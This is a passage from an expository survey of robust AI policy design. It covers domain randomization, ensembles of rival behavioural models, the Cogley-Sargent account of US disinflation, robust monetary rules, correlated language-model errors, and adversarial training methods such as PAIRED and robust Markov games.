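x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

If the control u_t is always k times x_t, x shrinks only when a + k lies between −1 and 1, and no single k achieves this for both values of a. But setting u_t to −0.21 times the previous value, x_{t−1}, works for both. Without control, x grows by a factor of 1.21 every two steps whether a is positive or negative, so a correction based on x_{t−1} doesn't require knowing the sign of a.

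In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved bounds on the "sim-to-real gap", which is how much worse the best policy under randomization performs than the best policy for the real environment. This is the same quantity as regret. With finitely many possible environments, the total gap over H steps grows only as fast as log³H if the environments are easy enough to tell apart, and roughly as √H if they are harder to tell apart. In both cases the loss per step shrinks towards zero, because a policy with memory can identify its environment in a short time and then behave almost optimally.

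The result holds only if the real environment is among the simulated ones and every situation can be reached from every other in a limited time. If either condition fails, the gap can grow in proportion to H. Governments cannot count on either one. A tax that drives an industry abroad, for example, may do damage that a later tax cut cannot undo. Ten tax years is also a short time to learn about a population and benefit from the knowledge.

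Unlike friction, people can also mislead a designer that learns from them. In the example, workers with an η of 0.23 barely gain from building at a 39% tax. If they refuse to build for one year, the designer mistakes them for the other population and taxes them at 15% for the next nine years. Economists call this kind of problem the ratchet effect. It matters less when each person is one taxpayer among millions, and more for a company large enough to move the statistics by itself.

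### What roboticists have learned about ranges

Early successes made wide randomization ranges look attractive. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI used automatic domain randomization, which widens each range as the controller masters the current one, to train a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reviews this history and finds that engineers still set ranges largely by trial. It also describes a four-legged robot that could not be made to walk by randomization alone. The engineers first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

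Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022) showed in *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that the same randomization ranges can help or hurt. They trained a robot arm to reach a target and stay there, with or without random delays, joint stiffness and sensor noise. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The arm trained with all three kinds of randomness had the worst average score in simulation (−107, against −77 without randomization) but the best score of any learned controller on the real robot (−109, against −143). When they lowered the maximum joint speed in training and kept the same ranges, the arm trained with randomization scored −197 on the real robot, and the arm trained without it scored −129. The lower speed limit had made the task harder to learn, and the randomness made it harder still. The researchers caution that they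 have not established whether these differences are statistically significant.

Recent experiments find that modest randomization helps against modest errors. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pole while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Randomization lowered the drone's average training score from 428 to 398 but raised its score on 1,000 randomized tests from 440 to 643.

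Training on a very wide range of values can be nearly useless, even when the range includes the true ones. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained controllers on one simulated pendulum and used another, with a hidden mass and length, to stand in for reality. With no measurements and no randomization, the average score was −771. Training on a range wide enough to include the hidden values raised it only to −749. Using ten test runs to estimate the mass and length raised it to −344. Adding randomization around such estimates made the controller worse.

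This is a reason to measure whatever can be measured, but the experiment was unusually well suited to measurement because the simulator had the right equations and only two unknown numbers. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful when the equations are wrong. A government can't run such quick trials, although it can use past tax records to narrow some ranges.

Randomizing a simulator's parameters over wider ranges cannot correct wrong equations. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that random parameters can produce only the kinds of error that the simulator's equations allow. They instead disturbed a humanoid robot's joints with small neural networks, redrawing the weights each episode, so the disturbance depended on the robot's movements in arbitrary ways. The resulting controllers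 coped better with unfamiliar conditions, both in simulation and on the real robot. Economists could disturb simulated people's utility functions in a similar way, though that would not add missing actions such as hiding income.

Averaging also causes a problem when a policy has to respect a limit. Suppose a designer must keep unemployment below 10%, and its three equally likely models predict 6%, 6% and 15%. The average is 9%, so the policy passes, although it breaks the limit badly under one model. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure on real machines. When a toy race car and a four-legged robot were trained using plain domain randomization with a limit on unsafe behaviour, both met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in the real world.

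Their remedy, also called SPiDR, has several randomly drawn simulators predict what will happen next at each step, and it treats the step as more dangerous the more their predictions vary. Robots trained this way stayed within the limit in the real world. The four-legged robot performed about as well as under plain randomization, and the car did better because it no longer overshot its target. When As and colleagues varied the number of simulators, eight were enough. The method added little computing time.

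A tax designer could use the same idea by avoiding schedules for which its behavioural models predict very different responses. The method does not protect against a mistake that all the models share, because they will agree on the wrong prediction. The safety guarantee that As and colleagues prove likewise holds only if reality is not too far from the simulators. A simpler precaution, which *Physical AI* (2026) recommends for robots, is to report results for separate groups of conditions as well as the overall average.

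### The evidence from economics

Few studies have trained a policy designer on populations with randomized preferences and rationality. Most of the economic evidence comes from studies that either vary rationality realistically without a designer or use a designer with a single population.

Evans and Ganesh provide the best evidence that varied, limited rationality describes people better than perfect rationality does. They compared three kinds of simulated agents with students in laboratory experiments. Besides playing the retailers' game, the students acted as firms deciding how much to produce in markets with two or three competitors, and as producers forecasting a price that depended on everyone's forecasts. Evans and Ganesh drew each agent's λ from a normal distribution and fitted only the distribution's mean and spread, using half of the data. They tested the predictions on the other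 half and repeated the procedure five times. The table gives the typical prediction error.

| Experiment | Participants | Perfectly rational | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Varied, limited rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two firms | 64 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three firms | 66 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Price forecasts | 36 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The agents that best fitted the data were never perfectly rational or all alike. In the two-firm market, students favoured round numbers such as 15 and 25. Giving agents the same habit made them fit the data much better, but Evans and Ganesh added it only after seeing the results.

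These are large improvements for a model with two free parameters. But both halves of the data come from games with the same rules, so the test does not show whether a λ fitted under one policy would predict behaviour under another, as a policy designer needs it to. Domain randomization would start from the fitted mean and spread, and the simulator would have to vary both between episodes.

In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 firms that set prices and production by rules of thumb, then replaced between 1 and 20 of them with firms that learned to maximize profit. Total output rose with the number of profit-maximizers, but the economy also became less stable under some of their strategies. An AI policy designer trained with one mix of firms could therefore misjudge the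 output and stability of an economy with a different mix.

The simulation by Karten and colleagues includes a policy designer, and its workers are more varied than most. Each worker's skill level comes from a distribution fitted to the 2023 American Community Survey. The workers' biographies also affect their behaviour. Simulated teachers stayed satisfied with their taxes across a wide range of working hours, while entrepreneurs became dissatisfied beyond about 50 hours a week. In the version with these satisfaction judgements, the designer's taxes raised social welfare 93% above its level under the actual US federal rates. A direct search over variations on the US schedule raised it by 114%.

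But the simulator draws the workers' skills only once per run, and the same small language model plays every worker. If that model exaggerates how much people resent taxes, it does so for teachers and entrepreneurs alike, and drawing more biographies will not correct the error. Karten and colleagues also sampled characteristics such as age and occupation separately, so the combinations only roughly match those in the real population.

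*ADAGE* (2025) also trains a tax designer with households that adapt to its decisions, and finds higher welfare than in an economy without taxes. It does not describe training the designer on households whose preferences or rationality change between episodes. Researchers already have the parts for such an experiment: a designer that adjusts taxes every year, a network that can play many types of people, and a simulator that can redraw the population.

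## Ensembles of rival behavioural models

Drawing a new value of η changes how strongly simulated workers respond to a tax, but not how they make decisions. The models in an ensemble can also differ in how simulated people form expectations, what they pay attention to, or whether they optimize at all.

Suppose a government announces that next year's top tax rate will fall from 40% to 20%. Workers who plan ahead postpone some income until the lower rate applies, so this year's revenue drops. Workers who assume taxes won't change carry on as before. Changing η would alter how much income the planners postpone, but it would not make the other workers react to the announcement. A designer trained only on people who ignore announcements would learn that announcing a tax cut early does not reduce revenue before the cut.

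An ensemble could include optimizing agents like the AI Economist's workers, which respond to untried policies but are more rational than people. It could also include rule-followers like the firms that Brusatin and colleagues simulated, which take little compute to run but follow their rules even when a new tax makes those rules costly. Models that imitate human data, like Mi and colleagues' households, can reproduce habits well but reactions poorly. Language-model agents can respond to any policy researchers can put into words, though nobody can be sure they respond as people would.

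### Training and weighting

To train a designer on its average performance across the ensemble, the simulator picks one member at the start of each episode, with a probability equal to that member's weight. For maxmin or minimax regret, it has to run every member under the current policy.

Every model in the ensemble has to take the same policies as input and produce the same measure of welfare. A rule-follower has no utility function, so researchers cannot add up utilities across an ensemble that contains one. Equality times productivity works as a measure because it depends only on how many coins people have.

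Researchers can start with equal weights or their own judgement, then update the weights with Bayes' theorem:

p_new(m) = p(m) L(m) / Σ_m′ p(m′) L(m′)

Here L(m) is the probability that model m assigned to the new data. In the earlier example, the three models had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the government raises a tax and hours worked fall by 3%, a result to which the models had assigned probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%. Multiplying each model's earlier probability by its L(m) gives 0.06 in all three cases, so the models are now equally likely, and a designer that averages over them switches from policy A to policy B.

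### Why US disinflation came late

US inflation rose during the 1960s, stayed high through the 1970s and fell sharply only in the early 1980s. Yet by the early 1970s the data already showed that higher inflation was not buying lower unemployment. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, explain the delay by simulating a central bank that averages over three models of how inflation and unemployment are related:

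- In the Samuelson-Solow model, higher inflation can lower unemployment permanently.
- In the Solow-Tobin model, it lowers unemployment for a while, but unemployment eventually returns to a natural rate that does not depend on inflation.
- In the Lucas-Sargent model, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment. People anticipate the bank's systematic policy, so that policy cannot reduce unemployment even temporarily, and the best choice is zero inflation.

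Every quarter from 1960 to 2002, the simulated bank re-estimates each model's coefficients, updates the three probabilities and chooses the policy with the lowest average loss. The loss is the discounted sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation. The Samuelson-Solow model starts with a probability of 0.98 and the other two with 0.01 each, because economists had not yet invented them.

The Samuelson-Solow model's probability stayed close to 1 until 1970, then fell almost to zero within five years as inflation and unemployment rose together. The Lucas-Sargent model reached about 0.5 by 1973 and almost 1 by 1975. Even so, at the end of 1975 the bank planned to lower inflation only from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years, rather than adopt zero inflation.

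The bank ruled out zero inflation because of what the other two models predicted. If unemployment grows by a factor g each quarter, the discounted loss j quarters ahead is proportional to (βg²)^j, where β is the bank's quarterly discount factor of about 0.99. The sum is finite only if g is below 1/√β, or about 1.005. For most of the period before 1985, at least one of the two models predicted faster growth than this under zero inflation. However small that model's probability, multiplying it by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss. Raising the Solow-Tobin model's initial probability from 0.01 to 0.6 hardly changed the bank's policy in the 1970s.

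The bank averaged over its models but behaved almost as if it were following maxmin. Inflation fell once new data had changed the two models' coefficients enough that they no longer predicted a depression. By 1992 they implied that zero inflation would raise unemployment by only a few percentage points.

This account of the history is plausible but not proven. The simulated bank often chose higher and more volatile inflation than the United States actually had. A simpler explanation is that policymakers had not updated their beliefs. Cogley and Sargent note that leading policy economists writing in 1978 still gave high probability to models like the first two. One of them, Arthur Okun, estimated that using a recession to lower inflation would cost roughly $200 billion of output per percentage point.

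The predicted disaster also depended on whether economists used unemployment to explain inflation or the reverse. In the 1970s, the two had almost no short-run correlation. If unemployment is used to explain inflation, as Cogley and Sargent did for the first two models, even high unemployment barely lowers inflation, so the economy loses roughly a quarter to three-fifths of a year's output for each percentage point that inflation falls. If inflation is used to explain unemployment, the same data imply that lowering inflation barely raises unemployment, and the loss is close to zero. When an unlikely model determines a policy, researchers should check which assumptions produce the disaster it predicts.

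A tax designer can have the same problem only if its objective allows very large losses. Equality times productivity cannot fall below zero, so a policy that yields welfare of 100 under the likely models and zero under a model with a probability of 1% still averages 99. A sum of isoelastic utilities does allow very large losses when η is 1 or more, because utility then falls without limit as a person's money runs out. A designer with that objective would avoid any policy that left someone with nothing under even the least likely model.

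Statisticians sometimes drop models whose probability falls below a threshold, a method called Occam's window. In 1975 this could have removed both models that predicted disaster, leading the bank to choose zero inflation. Without a threshold, researchers who keep adding exotic models may find that every policy leads to infinite loss under at least one model.

Bayesian updating also needs informative data. The three models are hard to tell apart while policy follows a fixed rule, and differ mainly in what they predict when the rule changes. A designer could change its policy on purpose to learn more, but Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, found little benefit. They used two models that fitted US data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well but implied very different policies. A central bank that experimented deliberately did barely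 better than one that only learned from events.

### One interest-rate rule for several models

Monetary economists have also looked for a single rule that works under rival models without any learning. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, used three models of the US economy. In the forward-looking model, inflation and output depend on what people expect to happen. In the backward-looking model they depend on past values, as if people expected the future to resemble the recent past. The mixed model has both features. The central bank sets the interest rate i by the rule

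i_t = ρ i_{t−1} + (1 − ρ + a) v_t + b y_t

where v is average inflation over the past year and y is the gap between actual and potential output. The loss is a weighted sum of the variances of inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate. The table shows how far each rule's loss exceeds the lowest achievable in each model, when inflation and output count equally and interest-rate changes count half as much.

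| Rule chosen to do best in | Forward-looking | Mixed | Backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| All three, equal weights | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| The worst of the three | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For comparison, the actual loss in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s.

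The rule for the forward-looking model sets ρ at 1.5, so each rise in interest rates leads to larger ones later. This works if people anticipate the later rises and cut their spending at once. In the backward-looking model people don't anticipate them, and the growing interest-rate swings destabilize the economy. Designing a rule for a wider range of parameter values in the forward-looking model can make this worse. A rule that the economist Marc Giannoni had designed to withstand errors in that model's coefficients reacted even more strongly to past interest rates.

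The equal-weight rule, with ρ at 0.6, does reasonably well in every model. The worst-case rule does badly in the backward-looking model because losses in the mixed model are high under any rule. It lowers the mixed model's loss from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises the backward-looking model's loss from 12.7 to 21.5. A designer that compares raw welfare across behavioural models could make the same poor trade, which minimax regret would discourage.

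Compromise works here because each model has a high "fault tolerance": its loss rises slowly as the rule moves away from that model's best rule. When Levin and Williams assumed that the bank cared about inflation but not output, fault tolerance was low and the equal-weight rule's average loss was 57% to 75% above the minimum. Under that assumption, the best rule for the backward-looking model responds strongly to the output gap, because policy in that model can affect inflation only through output, while the best rules for the other two models barely respond to it.

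Levin and Williams also tried the equal-weight rule in five models they had not used to choose it. With the same weights as in the table, its loss was 5% to 52% above the minimum, which is worse than in the original three models but not disastrous.

Simple rules seem to be the most robust to a change of model. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, found that complicated rules tuned to one model typically performed poorly in others. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, by Levin, Wieland and Williams (2008), identifies a rule that does well in five models by responding to forecast inflation one year ahead. Rules that used forecasts further ahead were less robust. An AI designer's neural network has far more parameters than any of these rules, so it can fit the quirks of a single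 behavioural model even more closely.

Robust methods can also protect against the wrong thing. In *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) simulated a central bank that keeps re-estimating a mistaken model and so drifts into needlessly high inflation. They tested three kinds of protection. A method that assumed very little about where the model was wrong was too strong. A method that treated the problem as errors in the model's parameters was too weak and misdirected. Protection aimed narrowly at the actual flaw avoided the high inflation and raised welfare. Researchers building an ensemble therefore need some idea of which assumptions are most doubtful, and should choose models that disagree about them.

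### When the members are wrong together

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the members make different mistakes. If n models have errors of the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two is r, the variance of their average error is

σ² [ r + (1 − r)/n ]

Ten models reduce the typical error by 68% with no correlation, but by only 26% with a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand models would reduce it by only 29%.

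Correlations of this size are realistic for language models. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) asked six models to answer 60 opinion-survey questions as people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real answers. The models shared 58% of their error variance, so that much remained after averaging, compared with about 17% if their errors had been independent. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.5.

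*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The 0.77 probably overstates the models' shared bias, because two forecasters who rightly give an event a 50% chance will both miss by 0.5 in the same direction, whether or not it happens.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

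Errors in simulated behaviour also tend to be in the same direction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews experiments with strategic games and finds that language models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions than people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), nine models playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas matched people's overall level of cooperation but varied less than people do. If every language model makes simulated taxpayers too cooperative, a designer will underestimate tax evasion however many models it trains on.

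However, some claims about how similar models are go too far. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that much of this similarity could come from answering the same prompt, though some similarity remained beyond that. They also found that the original measure classed 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas as near-identical. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models also differ in how strongly they respond to experimental treatments. A policy designer needs this kind of variety because a policy change, such as a new tax rate, is a treatment too.

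A designer can tolerate an error that is the same under every policy, because it cancels when policies are compared. In Zerhoudi's study, 65% of the models' shared error was constant across countries and cancelled in comparisons between them. Disagreement among the models was also a better warning sign for these comparisons. Given one wrong comparison and one acceptable one, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 87% of the time. But when Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement, 55% of the rest were still wrong, down from 64%, counting only comparisons the data could settle. The study does not test whether errors cancel between tax policies, or how reliable the simulators remain once a designer optimizes against them.

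Near-copies in an ensemble also distort averaging. If eight of ten equally weighted members are language models, their common bias gets 80% of the weight. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the weight first among kinds of model, then among the members of each kind. Under maxmin, a copy neither does harm nor adds protection, because it leaves the minimum unchanged. Neither averaging nor maxmin helps if every member omits the same response, such as hiding income.

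Decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of options instead of writing text, could add some variety. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared them with language models on a household spending survey, several economic games and a field experiment with job applicants. The best decision models matched the spread of human choices more closely in all three settings, although language models were better at reproducing the most typical choice in the games. When the wage gap between two jobs changed, the decision models shifted gradually between them, as people did, while language models switched abruptly. A tax designer trained only on simulated people who switch abruptly would tend to set rates just below the switching point, where a small error about real people could be expensive.

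## Training against an adversary

An ensemble contains only a few of the possible populations, and random sampling can miss the worst ones. Suppose simulated people have five parameters, and a policy fails badly only when each parameter lies in one particular tenth of its range. One population in 100,000 meets that condition, so it would take about 300,000 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding one. Researchers can instead train a second learner, the adversary, to search for populations for which the designer's policies work badly.

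### The training loop

The adversary earns more reward the lower welfare falls, so it and the designer have opposite aims:

max_π min_ν W(π, ν)

Here W(π, ν) is welfare under the policy π when the adversary follows the strategy ν. At the start of each episode, a tax designer's adversary might choose how risk-averse, patient and rational people are, within limits the researchers set.

This approach became popular in robotics. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk, hop or swim while an adversary pushed on chosen parts of their bodies. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the robot experiences something like a push against its direction of motion. In policy design, their training loop would look like this:

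1. Start with an untrained designer and an untrained adversary.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the designer to raise welfare.
3. Hold the designer fixed and train the adversary to lower welfare.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither learner improves.

In the earlier example with three policies and three behavioural models, a designer that starts with model 1 learns policy A, which yields welfare of 100. The adversary then switches to model 3, under which A yields only 20. The designer responds with C, which yields 58. The adversary can't lower welfare under C any further, so training stops at C, the maxmin policy.

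After each change to the tax or the population, the simulated people need time to adapt. Without it, the adversary may exploit their temporary confusion instead of finding a real weakness in the tax.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each task. On average, controllers trained with an adversary earned more reward than those trained without one, even when nothing disturbed them, and they coped better with changes in mass and friction. But the researchers had to limit the adversary's force, because an adversary that is too strong can make the task impossible.

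### Why one adversary is often not enough

A designer can learn to beat one adversary without becoming robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that tries to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to lean north, and a south wind may then topple it. Similarly, a tax designer whose adversary always made people impatient could learn a schedule that a more patient population would exploit.

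Vinitsky and colleagues tested for this by repeating the training with different random seeds, then pairing each robot with adversaries from other runs. Robots trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same powers. The score at the end of training therefore did not predict worst-case performance. Robots trained against three adversaries generally held up against unfamiliar ones.

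The method starts several adversaries from different random settings and picks one at random for each episode. If the robot becomes too specialized against one adversary, another can learn to exploit that weakness. The table shows average reward on tests with unfamiliar combinations of friction.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
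|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Using more adversaries helped a lot with Hopper, a one-legged robot, but made almost no difference with the four-legged Ant. Domain randomization did better than adversaries on both, but it did badly on Half-Cheetah, where training the controller to do well at the lowest friction levels made it worse at most others. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. Adversarial training was less sensitive to the researchers' choice of range, but these results do not show that it is generally better.

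Adding adversaries has diminishing returns. The test score on Hopper rose until there were three adversaries, then began to fall. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this happened because they kept the total amount of training constant, so each additional adversary left less experience for the others. They don't know exactly why several adversaries work better than one.

### Finding stronger adversaries

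A designer trained against a uniform mix of adversaries can do well on average by beating the weak ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the average over the k most damaging adversaries in a group. If k is 1, this is maxmin, and extra adversaries only make the worst case easier to find. If k covers the whole group, it is Vinitsky and colleagues' method. Values in between resemble the worst-tail criterion and keep one implausible adversary from determining the policy by itself.

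To compare the methods, Dong and colleagues froze each finished controller and trained new adversaries against it. In the scores below, higher is better.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Uniform group | Worst k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

This is a much harder test than varying the friction, and ordinary adversarial training barely helped two of the three robots. The worst-k method did best on all three, though its results varied considerably between runs.

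Another approach is to keep old adversaries. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) reviews one such method, policy-space response oracles, which adds a newly trained adversary to a pool in each round and then calculates how often to use each one. The designer is less likely to forget how to handle early adversaries because they stay in the pool.

The strength of the adversary during training also matters. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, note that alternating training can be unstable even in very simple control problems. They begin with an adversary that acts at random and make it gradually more rational:

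max_μ min_ν J(μ, ν) + β H(μ) − α H(ν)

J is the robot's expected reward, μ and ν are the strategies of the robot and the adversary, and H is entropy. Like λ in the quantal response formula, α sets how random the adversary is, and lowering it towards zero makes the adversary fully rational. The robot first learns the task, then learns to withstand attacks. This approach outperformed Pinto and colleagues' method across several walking and navigation tasks. However, the randomness is used only to make training easier, not to model how real people behave.

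A controller can also include the worst disturbance in its own estimate of future reward. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this method and reports a score of 1,936 for a walking robot under the strongest attack, compared with 1,415 for the best alternative. Training with random noise gave small and inconsistent gains.

Even a strong adversary may miss the worst case. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that the adversary settings that did the most damage to one trained agent often failed against another, so researchers need to tune adversaries separately for each agent they test. The paper uses 2,328 adversaries per agent, whereas earlier studies used as few as 30. Testing a tax designer against a few standard adversaries could make it look much safer than it is.

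### Rewarding the adversary for regret

An adversary trained only to minimize welfare isn't rewarded for choosing populations the designer can learn from. If one population yields zero welfare under every policy, the adversary will always choose it, and the designer will learn nothing about which policies are better.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, found this problem in mazes. Their adversary placed the walls, the goal and the starting point, and when its reward was the agent's failure, it had an incentive to make the goal unreachable. They proposed a method called PAIRED, which rewards the adversary for the agent's regret. In policy design it would work as follows:

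1. The adversary chooses a population.
2. The designer and a second designer each set policies for that population.
3. The simulator estimates regret as the second designer's welfare minus the first designer's.
4. The adversary and the second designer learn to increase this difference, while the first designer learns to reduce it.

The adversary now gets no reward for a hopeless population, because both designers fail on it. It gets a reward only when the second designer handles a population better than the first does. As the first designer improves, easy populations stop producing a reward, so the adversary has to find harder ones.

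Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a welfare-minimizing adversary and 0% for those trained with domain randomization. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. In an experiment with a hopping robot, the researchers gradually raised the limit on the adversary's force. At full strength, the welfare-minimizing adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task achievable.

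Regret is hard to measure. Training a separate designer to find the best achievable welfare for each of a thousand populations would take a thousand training runs. PAIRED avoids most of this training by using one second designer for all of them, but the accuracy of its estimates depends on how good that designer is. If both designers have learned policy A in the earlier example, each gets 20 under model 3. Regret then appears to be zero, and it seems that no policy could do better under that model, although C would yield 58.

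Chance can also inflate the regret estimate. To reduce noise in the adversary's reward, Dennis and colleagues compared the second agent's best score over several attempts with the first agent's average. If two equally good tax designers each ran four episodes, and welfare varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, this formula would give a regret of about 10. The adversary could then earn rewards by choosing populations with unpredictable economies.

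Dennis and colleagues prove that the first designer's policy satisfies minimax regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the second designer jointly do the best they can. Without that coordination, they can show only that the first designer does at least as well as the second in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the second designer performs poorly.

Training may never reach an equilibrium. In the earlier example, the designer can cycle between A and C even if the adversary has the exact regrets. If the designer uses A, the adversary picks model 3, where A's regret is 38. The designer switches to C, and the adversary picks model 1, where C's regret is 40. The designer then returns to A. It never tries B, whose largest regret is only 15. Training on an equal mix of models 1 and 3 would lead the designer to B, whose average regret is 11.5, compared with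 19 for A and 20 for C. This is another reason to keep old adversaries in a pool.

Learning can also stop too early. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. No agent can do well in both, so some regret always remains. If this regret is larger than the regret in any other maze, the adversary will keep presenting these two, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes. A tax designer could get stuck in the same way on two populations that behave alike until a reform and differently afterwards.

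The solution is to keep the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise in the two difficult mazes, then train it to minimize regret in the others. Repeating this process never increases the largest regret and can reduce regret elsewhere. The method works only where the agent can tell the remaining environments apart from the difficult ones. Continuing until the adversary has covered every environment would be impractical, so researchers have to stop before then.

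*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) adapts PAIRED to adversaries that play in the game themselves, and prevents them from doing damage by sabotaging themselves. One version keeps the first agent fixed and searches for its weaknesses, which would be a useful test for a finished tax designer. Simulated taxpayers can also be adversaries, within limits set by their own incentives.

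### An adversary in a simulated macroeconomy

Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of adversarial training for policy design in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy designer in a macroeconomic simulator with households, firms, a central bank and a government. They then changed the simulator to imitate the difference between a model and a real economy. Small changes made policies from ordinary training noticeably less effective.

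Agrawal describes the cause as sensitivity to wrong values of the environment's parameters. He lists two adversarial training schemes that made the policies more robust, both to the kinds of change used in training and to kinds they had not encountered.

The second result is more important because researchers cannot expect to anticipate every error in an economic model. One possible explanation is that the adversary discourages policies that depend on any precise details of the simulator. But the unfamiliar changes were also simulated, so the result shows only that robustness can carry over from one kind of error to another within a simulator. It may not carry over to a real economy.

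### Robust Markov games

Pinto and colleagues' method has no guarantee of finding the worst case, so theorists have asked when such a guarantee is possible. They start from a Markov game, in which several players act repeatedly and the next state depends only on the current state and their actions. In a robust Markov game, the players are also unsure of the model, and each judges a strategy by its worst case:

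V_i(s) = max_{π_i} min_{P ∈ U(s)} E_P [ r_i + γ V_i(s′) ]

V_i(s) is the value of state s to player i when the other players' strategies are fixed, r_i is the player's immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. U(s) is the set of models P that the player considers possible in state s. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, include uncertainty about the other players' rewards. In a robust equilibrium, no player can improve its worst case by changing only its own strategy.

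Such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and each set U(s) is closed and bounded. When one designer faces one adversary with the opposite aim, applying the formula repeatedly also converges to the correct worst-case value, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This guarantee does not hold for the neural networks in most policy designers, which only approximate the values. With several players whose aims partly conflict, there may be many equilibria, and learning may not converge to any of them.

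The formula also assumes that the adversary can choose a new model in every state, independently of its earlier choices. This assumption, called rectangularity, makes the mathematics manageable but describes people poorly, since their preferences do not change completely from one year to the next. It therefore makes the designer too cautious and removes its reason to learn. Suppose subsidy X yields welfare of 10 a year if people are patient and 0 if they are impatient, Y does the reverse, and Z yields 6 either way. If people's patience is fixed, the designer can try X for a year and switch to Y if it fails, which guarantees at least 90 over ten years. If the adversary can change everyone's patience each year, the designer cannot use one year's result to predict the next, and the most it can guarantee is 60, by using Z every year.

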